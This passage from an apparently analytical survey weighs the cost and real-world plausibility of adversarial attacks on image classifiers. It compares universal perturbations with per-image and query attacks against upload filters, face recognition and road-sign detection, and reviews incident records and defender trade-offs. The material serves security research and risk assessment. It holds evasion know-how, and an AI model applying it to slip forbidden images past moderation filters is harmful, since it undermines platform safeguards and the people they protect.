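In a hypothetical case, the pattern costs $400, roughly the price of the eight GPU-days above, and works on 40% of pictures. The per-image attack costs one cent per picture, or 18 seconds on the same rented processor, and works on 60%. The two attacks break even on cost per success at 400 × 0.6 / (0.4 × 0.01) = 60,000 pictures.

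| Pictures | Universal pattern, cost per success | Per-image attack, cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | 1.7 cents |
| 1,000 | $1 | 1.7 cents |
| 60,000 | 1.7 cents | 1.7 cents |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 cents | 1.7 cents |

With a universal pattern, an attacker who has one important picture would pay far more for a lower chance of success, but one with a million uploads would cut the cost per success by a factor of about 17. If *U* fell to $15 and nothing else changed, the break-even point would drop sharply to 2,250 pictures.

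For an attacker with a million pictures, the per-image attack can be the better choice even though it costs more per success. The universal pattern costs $400 in total and gets 400,000 pictures through, while the per-image attack costs $10,000 and gets 600,000 through. The extra 200,000 successes cost $9,600, or 4.8 cents each, so the per-image attack is better if each extra success is worth more than that to the attacker.

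For the original algorithm, the break-even point doesn't depend on prices, because the algorithm builds its pattern out of per-image perturbations. It computes at most one perturbation per training picture on each pass, so with *m* pictures and *s* passes, *U* is at most about *smc* and the break-even point is at most about *smq*/*p*. Assuming five passes (an invented figure) and a per-image attack that always succeeds on the attacker's own copy of GoogLeNet, the pattern made from 10,000 training pictures breaks even by about 63,000 attacked pictures, and the weaker pattern made from 500 breaks even by about 8,300.

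An attacker who holds a million files could also use a generator attack, which spreads its initial computation over many pictures, as a universal pattern does. The universal pattern takes less computation than attacks that optimise afresh for every picture, but it has little advantage over a generator unless the attacker cannot see the pictures.

### What a failed attempt costs

A query attack needs no surrogate model, so most of the work is in making queries. Xu and colleagues say a targeted attack usually needs 5,000 to 50,000 queries when the attacker can see only the target model's final label. One recent method they cite succeeds on 36–48% of ImageNet pictures with 5,000 queries.

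Those figures make query attacks look more expensive than they are for an attacker who will accept any wrong label. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, report that the first untargeted attack of this kind needed over 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably, and that later work cut the number by one to three orders of magnitude. They also argue that the total is the wrong thing to count when the target is a security filter. A harmless query to such a filter costs very little (Facebook users could upload 1,000 pictures to an album at once), but a query that the filter flags as forbidden may get the account suspended. They propose the measure

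cost = *Q*_total · *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged · *c*_flagged,

where *Q*_total counts all queries, *Q*_flagged counts those the filter flags, *c*₀ is the small basic cost of any query and *c*_flagged is the much larger penalty for a flagged one.

Debenedetti and colleagues ran existing attacks against an ImageNet ResNet-50, treating each picture's original class as the forbidden one. The table gives the median number of queries each attack needed to bring the median perturbation down to the stated limit. The length limit is converted to the 0–255 scale.

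| Attack | Limit | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | Length 2,550 | 9,731 | 4,975 (51%) |
| Boundary | Length 2,550 | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| Sign-OPT | Length 2,550 | 2,873 | 1,528 (53%) |
| HopSkipJump | Length 2,550 | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| HopSkipJump | 8/255 per pixel value | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| RayS | 8/255 per pixel value | 328 | 244 (74%) |

At least half the queries raise an alarm because these attacks locate the boundary between labels by sending queries that fall on both sides of it. Many of them measure the distance to the boundary by repeatedly halving an interval. Debenedetti and colleagues instead approach the boundary from the permitted side, so that one flagged query is enough to locate it, but this takes many more harmless queries. For RayS, the change cut flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and multiplied harmless ones by 2.1 to 3.4. The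 trade-off was much worse for HopSkipJump under the length limit, where flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and harmless ones rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. That makes sense only if a flagged query is about 1,000 times as bad for the attacker as a harmless one.

*Rewriting the Budget* (2025) therefore proposes minimising the total cost of all queries, not just the number flagged. It shifts the search towards low-cost queries only as far as the difference in cost justifies. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* questions whether such savings are enough, arguing that even a few hundred flagged queries give defenders plenty of warning to respond with rate limits, block lists or human review.

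A universal pattern compares well on this measure. If it succeeds on a share *p* of pictures, the attacker fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times per success on average. At *p* = 5% that is 19 failures, far below the 244 flagged queries that RayS typically needs. But the attacker can't choose which picture gets through, as they can with a query attack.

Compared with per-image transfer attacks, the universal pattern does worse once failures have a price. Let each failure cost *f*. The cost per success becomes

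(*U*/*N* + (1 − *p*)*f*) / *p* for the universal pattern and (*c* + (1 − *q*)*f*) / *q* for the per-image attack.

With enough pictures *U*/*N* vanishes. If the per-image attack succeeds more often (*q* > *p*), the universal pattern then remains cheaper only while

*f* < *cp* / (*q* − *p*).

In the invented example, this limit is two cents. If the attacker must buy a $1 replacement account after each failure, each success costs about 68 cents with the per-image attack and at least $1.50 with the universal pattern, however many pictures there are. A universal pattern saves so little on computing that a slightly higher failure rate can cancel the saving.

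### Time, surrogates and blind attempts

Supporters of universal attacks object that this comparison assumes a per-image attack is possible. Xu and Singh argue that per-image attacks are unrealistic because the attacker must know the input in advance, compute a perturbation for it in real time and combine the two exactly. For this reason they leave per-image attacks out of their comparison, though they concede that a universal pattern of the same size fools fewer pictures.

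The 18-second attack in the example would be too slow for live video, but the delay doesn't matter for uploads, where the attacker has the file and can take as long as needed.

Critics can argue that computing is not the main obstacle. At the assumed rental price, every X-Transfer run in the table costs less than $400, though that excludes any patterns that failed to transfer. Alecci and colleagues got stuck earlier, on how to train a surrogate for a company's service without knowing its data. Mao and colleagues found which of their 180 attack settings worked best only by trying all of them on the services. An attacker can start from their best setting, but it may not be the best on another service.

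The attacker also has to find out whether the pattern works, and the only sure way is to submit pictures. Suppose they test five candidate patterns on 50 uploads each. If the patterns succeed 30% of the time on average, 175 of the 250 uploads fail, which is not far below the number of flagged queries in a RayS attack on a single picture. With 50 uploads per pattern, each measured success rate has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the attacker can tell a good pattern from a useless one but can't rank two decent ones. If the platform hides posts without notice or removes them days later, the attacker may misjudge whether a pattern works.

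The attacker has to do this blind testing only once. If the attacker then uses the pattern on a million pictures, 175 failures hardly matter, but for a single picture they defeat the purpose of a transfer attack, which is to avoid querying the target. The need for blind testing therefore strengthens the earlier conclusion that universal patterns suit attackers with many pictures.

Readers can rarely work out such totals from published results. For query attacks, Debenedetti and colleagues ask researchers to report both total and flagged queries, so that readers can apply their own prices. The equivalent for transfer attacks would be to report how many surrogates and patterns the researchers tried before arriving at the published one.

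### A transferred pattern as a head start

An attacker can also start a query attack from a pattern that already transfers fairly well. Xu and colleagues tested this on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the Sign Flip Attack and a perturbation limit of 16/255. The Sign Flip Attack is a query method that flips the signs of a few values in the perturbation at a time and keeps the changes that help. Starting from the UnivIntruder pattern lowered the average number of queries from 10,522 to 2,350, and half the images needed 12 or fewer.

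If half the pictures took at most 12 queries, the other half must have averaged about 4,700 to produce the overall average. Many of the quick successes probably needed little beyond the pattern itself, since at this budget it produced the chosen label on 35% of pictures across several ResNets without any queries.

An attacker with many interchangeable pictures could give up on each one after 12 queries and would need at most about 24 queries per success, a number that an ordinary user might send. An attacker with one particular picture has an even chance of finishing almost at once and otherwise faces thousands of queries. The perturbation is also specific to its picture, so the attacker has to repeat the queries for each new one.

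## What real attackers want and what they have done

An attack that takes few resources may still not be worth making. The fifth premise also requires that success gives the attacker something they want and could not get more easily another way. Several groups of security researchers doubt that it does. They mainly criticize a rule used in most of the experiments, that the attacker is given a picture and may change it only by a small amount.

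### Who needs an invisible change?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Well over fifty recent papers on defences assumed that attackers could make only small changes to an image, but these papers seldom mentioned a real-world case and almost never discussed one at length.

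Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the restrictions they actually face:

| Restriction on the attacker | Example |
|---|---|
| The result must look identical to a picture the attacker did not choose | None found |
| The content of a given picture must survive | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| The input must not look suspicious | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
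| The input must carry a certain kind of content | Spam, malware, any objectionable picture on a social network |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The budget rule fits only the first row, and fits it badly, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but usually changes the pixel values by far more than the budget allows.

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will accept a cropped or re-filmed picture as long as they can follow the fight. Pirates already make such changes. Spammers often build their images from scratch, so their images don't have to resemble an original. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a faint change may go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny. But an attacker who fails with a faint change can try a visible one or start from a different picture.

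They also discuss who moves first, which matters for universal perturbations. If an attacker uses a fixed procedure that does not depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect its outputs and train on them. Reusing a pattern computed on a surrogate model is such a procedure, at least until the attacker switches to a new one. Most research assumes the defender moves first, which favours the attacker.

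### The view from inside deployed systems

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes a team with full access to deployed machine-learning systems that had millions of users. The team often found weaknesses in the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs. For example, if one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models processed data they were not built to handle.

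Even attackers who knew every component and parameter seldom succeeded on their first attempt, so the team suggests cutting off users who submit several bad inputs. In video, physical attacks also worked in some frames and failed in others, and a system could treat that inconsistency as a warning.

The team argues that small pixel changes are the wrong thing to worry about, because most attackers cannot make them and those who can alter pixels directly can replace the whole picture. This is convincing for an intruder with access to a camera's data stream, but much less so for uploads, because someone who wants to post a forbidden picture gains nothing by replacing it with a harmless one. For uploads, the argument for worrying less about small pixel changes has to rest on how well visible edits work.

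### Phishing pages, a spam filter and a contest

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Some of their evidence comes from a security company's detector of phishing pages, fake web pages that trick people into entering their passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 samples and passed them to human experts. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of these samples simply differed from anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

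MITRE, a US research organisation, maintains *ATLAS* (2020), a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. One of its records seems to describe the same investigation. In PromptRiskDB's copy of that record, *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 cases), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). These manual edits fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with that of real brands, but other parts of the system still identified the pages as phishing.

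This is good evidence that attackers often use crude methods, but weaker evidence that they don't use optimised ones. The researchers saw only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain, so they would have missed any perturbation that made it accept a page with high confidence.

In the second case, Facebook's spam detection, an attacker faces more than a classifier. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as long runs of queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. An attacker has to get past every layer and, because the system delays its response, cannot easily tell which one stopped an attempt.

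The third case is a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Query counts leave out the attacker's working time, which may cost more than the queries. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in money, and none included labour. The break-even calculation for universal patterns also leaves out labour. If making the $400 pattern also took ten hours of work at $40 an hour, the break-even point would double to 120,000 pictures.

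"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", the title of a paper by Apruzzese and colleagues, is a stronger claim than their evidence can support. In their conference slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

Even if the title were true, we could also learn little from it about the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without gradients by trying random changes and keeping the best ones. An attacker who downloads a finished universal pattern only has to add it to an image.

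### How much access outsiders have

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about who could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. Outsiders could generally either query the model and see its outputs or do neither. The survey found that research on query attacks assumes an impractical number of queries, but the basic assumptions behind all six types of attack it considered, including evasion, hold in some real systems.

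Strict limits on queries favour universal perturbations made on a surrogate model. But the attacker must still submit at least one altered input, so these perturbations are useless against a system that accepts nothing from outsiders. The survey covered AI projects of all kinds, so it can't show how many image classifiers fall into each group. Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, online communities and personal contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

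### Mass uploads past a content filter

Someone posting thousands of forbidden pictures only needs the filter to put them in any allowed class. An untargeted error is enough if it moves a picture from a forbidden class to an allowed one.

Attackers usually have little need to make their changes to an image invisible. People who want to see the picture will tolerate a border or a crop, and a harasser who posts a compromising photograph only needs to keep the victim recognisable. Invisibility matters more when the image's appearance has commercial value. For example, a website owner trying to get an advert past an ad blocker wants readers to see the advert as its designer intended.

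Cruder methods often work. Simple edits sometimes beat optimised attacks in tests by Alecci and colleagues, and random noise beat the average optimised attack on the cloud services that Mao and colleagues tested. The example of pirated video may not carry over to classifiers, because a copyright filter compares an upload with a stored original instead of sorting it into classes. Cropping may work better against such a comparison than against a classifier that detects weapons. None of these studies compares crops and overlays with a universal pattern on a working moderation filter.

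Uploads are still the best opportunity for using a universal perturbation, even though universality only saves the uploader some computing. The perturbation would be most useful against a filter that its operator had already trained on crops and overlays.

### Evading one identity check

A person banned from a building only needs the face-recognition system to fail to match them, whereas an impostor needs a targeted attack.

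Gilmer and colleagues point out that a guard at the door never sees the banned person's undisguised face, so the disguise has to look like an ordinary face but does not have to resemble the one underneath. A good prosthetic mask would help an impostor fool both the guard and the camera, while specially patterned glasses would fool only the camera. If nobody is watching, as with a stolen phone, the attacker can show the camera anything. Covering the face is less useful, because it attracts attention and a system that requires a match will refuse entry.

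Universality adds little for one person making a few attempts. The disguise has to work across poses and lighting, but not on thousands of different faces. One fixed pattern is also unlikely to work for a gang opening accounts in many victims' names, because each account has to match a different victim.

An untargeted pattern is more useful to a fraudster who registers their own face repeatedly, because it could stop the system from linking the new photographs to an old one. But if the pattern pushes all the new photographs towards the same embedding, the system may match them to each other.

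### Causing errors in a vehicle

An attacker who wants a car to crash may accept any dangerous error. Most errors, such as mistaking a parked van for a lorry, are not dangerous, so the usual example is a stop sign that the car fails to recognise.

Gilmer and colleagues compare altering a road sign to fool a classifier with knocking the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier, in any light and from any angle. Covering the sign is almost as simple. Wind already blows signs down, so designers have to make cars safe when a sign is missing. A car that handles missing signs safely should also cope when its classifier fails to detect a standing one.

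That reasoning does not extend to false signs, because precautions for a missing sign may not help a car that reads a speed limit as a higher one. But attackers have simpler methods here too, such as covering the sign with a picture of a different sign or projecting a false sign onto the road.

One advantage of subtly altering a road sign, rather than knocking it down, is that the change could mislead machines for weeks without drivers or road crews noticing. This would suit an attacker who wants to harm one manufacturer's cars or hide the sabotage. But the change only has to pass for dirt or graffiti, which is a much looser limit than changing each pixel by at most 10/255.

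Of the three attackers, this one most needs a pattern that works on unseen pictures, but the physical tests suggest that it is hard to make one work on a real car.

### Six ways to discount an alleged attack

Many reports of "real-world" attacks describe demonstrations by researchers. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, give six reasons for doubting that such a case represents a serious risk:

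1. The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal.
2. The attack would not give a real attacker what they want.
3. The defender could largely have prevented it by means other than machine learning.
4. Researchers tested it only in academic conditions, without the full system.
5. Researchers attacked a realistic or real system without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to.
6. A third party reported the weakness to the owner, who acted on it, but no malicious use may have occurred.

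They applied this list to eight cases, most of them from ATLAS:

| Case | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|
| Adding harmless text to malware to evade Cylance's antivirus product | 6 |
| Copying a translation model by querying it | 2, 4, 5 |
| A leak of a face-recognition service's data and code | 6 |
| A printed patch on a hat, to avoid face recognition | 1, 2, 4 |
| A transfer attack on the security company Proofpoint's spam filter | 2, 6 |
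| Fraud against a Chinese tax office's face-recognition system | 3 |
| Microsoft's alleged copying of Google's search results | None |
| A universal sound pattern against speaker recognition | 2, 3, 4 |

The Proofpoint case shows that transfer attacks can work on commercial products. The attackers read information that Proofpoint's filter left in emails, used it to build a copy of the model, and developed an attack against the copy that also worked on the original. Raff and colleagues consider the risk low because the rest of the detection system still worked.

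The only universal perturbation in the list is a sound. Researchers designed it to play while someone speaks, so that the system accepts the wrong speaker. It seems to work only in a room of known size and at a particular distance from the microphone.

The first three of the six reasons concern whether an attack made sense or was preventable, and the last three concern whether a malicious attack took place. An attack can be real even if it was preventable: the criminals got the money, although the tax office could have required fingerprints or registration in person.

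### The record of malicious attacks

MITRE (2023) cites the tax fraud as an adversarial attack that caused losses of over $77 million. The term "adversarial attack" could mislead readers who associate it with small perturbations. The criminals used stolen photographs to make deepfake videos of their victims. They then fed the videos to the face-recognition service through a virtual camera app, according to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of the ATLAS record. They thus replaced the picture rather than perturbing it, as *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* would predict.

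ATLAS also includes exercises, which are easy to mistake for crimes. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes one in which MITRE's own team attacked a commercial service. SecurityBrief UK reports another, in which testers used a deepfake video and a virtual camera to pass a simulated identity check for a financial app.

None of the cases described here is a confirmed malicious use of a universal perturbation against an image classifier. In the most direct search for such attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported incidents, and found no evidence that any of them involved adversarial examples or gradient computations.

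That search dates from 2022, so it can't rule out a later attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that intruders use gradients, but it repeats their finding without updating it. Grosse and colleagues mention evasion attacks that practitioners had reported in an earlier survey, so attackers clearly do try to evade models, whatever methods they use.

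### What the lack of reports can show

Defenders of the research reply that successful attacks may go unnoticed. The strength of this reply depends on how likely an attack is to become public. If a real attack would reach a public database with probability *r*, finding no report multiplies the odds that one has happened by 1 − *r*. If the probability of an attack was 50% beforehand, finding no report lowers it to 17% when *r* is 80%, but only to 47% when *r* is 10%.

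A serious car crash leads to an investigation, so *r* should be fairly high for vehicles. But when a forbidden picture gets through an upload filter, the operator may never find out, let alone learn why. The lack of reports is therefore most reassuring for vehicles, which are already difficult to attack, and least reassuring for upload filters, which are the easiest to attack.

Besides the absence of reports, the critics rely on the phishing pages and pirated videos, which are evidence of what attackers choose when they have several methods available.

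### Public patterns and shared encoders

A physical attack on a car requires expertise, as some of the criticism assumes, but an attack through uploaded images requires much less, because anyone can add a published universal pattern to a picture. MITRE lists public models, datasets and existing attack code among the resources an attacker can acquire. It labels the general technique of acquiring public AI material "Realized", which suggests that real attackers have used it.

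Public patterns lower the skill required, but cropping requires even less. Attackers have a reason to switch only if the pattern works better.

Shared components are a stronger reason for concern. Raff and colleagues note that developers very often start from networks pretrained on ImageNet, which makes some details of a target easy to guess. MITRE similarly says that organisations often train open-source architectures on their own data. If many products contain the same public encoder, an attacker could use one pattern against all of them, which would reduce the effort needed per user. A record of isolated past incidents would be a poor guide to that risk, because many products would fail at the same time.

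However, they would not be equally severe, because the vision-language models that Huang and colleagues tested reacted very differently even with the same type of encoder. Raff and colleagues also cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attackers. They add that retraining a model every few months can shorten the time an attack remains useful. Retraining may help less if each new version starts from the same encoder and keeps its weaknesses.

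### Preparing for attacks that nobody may be making

Whether a defender should pay for a more robust model depends on how common attacks are. Raff and colleagues compare an ordinary model of accuracy *A* with a robust one whose accuracy is lower by *z*. Let *p* be the share of inputs that are attacks. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model makes errors on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same and the extra training is free, the robust model is better when

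*z* < *A* · *p*.

With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the defender should give up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

The result changes greatly if errors caused by attackers are more expensive. If each costs *h* times as much as an ordinary error, the condition becomes

*z* < *A* · *p* · *h* / (1 − *p* + *p* · *h*).

With *h* = 100 and attacks still making up 1% of inputs, the defender could accept a loss of almost 48 points. If only one input in a million is an attack, the acceptable loss falls to about a hundredth of a point. Few operators can know *p* with any confidence, though Raff and colleagues suggest that checking a random sample of a model's answers by hand would give a likely upper limit.

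Testing is easier to justify than retraining because it doesn't reduce accuracy. An operator can apply public patterns to test pictures and learn how the system fails before an attacker does. Raff and colleagues also defend attack research as a way to learn what networks respond to, although they don't think it improves real deployments.

They expect the risk to grow as companies fix their other weaknesses, because adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest option left. They recommend that governments, banks and companies that supply models for other companies' products assess the risk now and strengthen their most exposed models. They also see a need for robust models where attackers may have stolen the model or can extract it from software on customers' devices.
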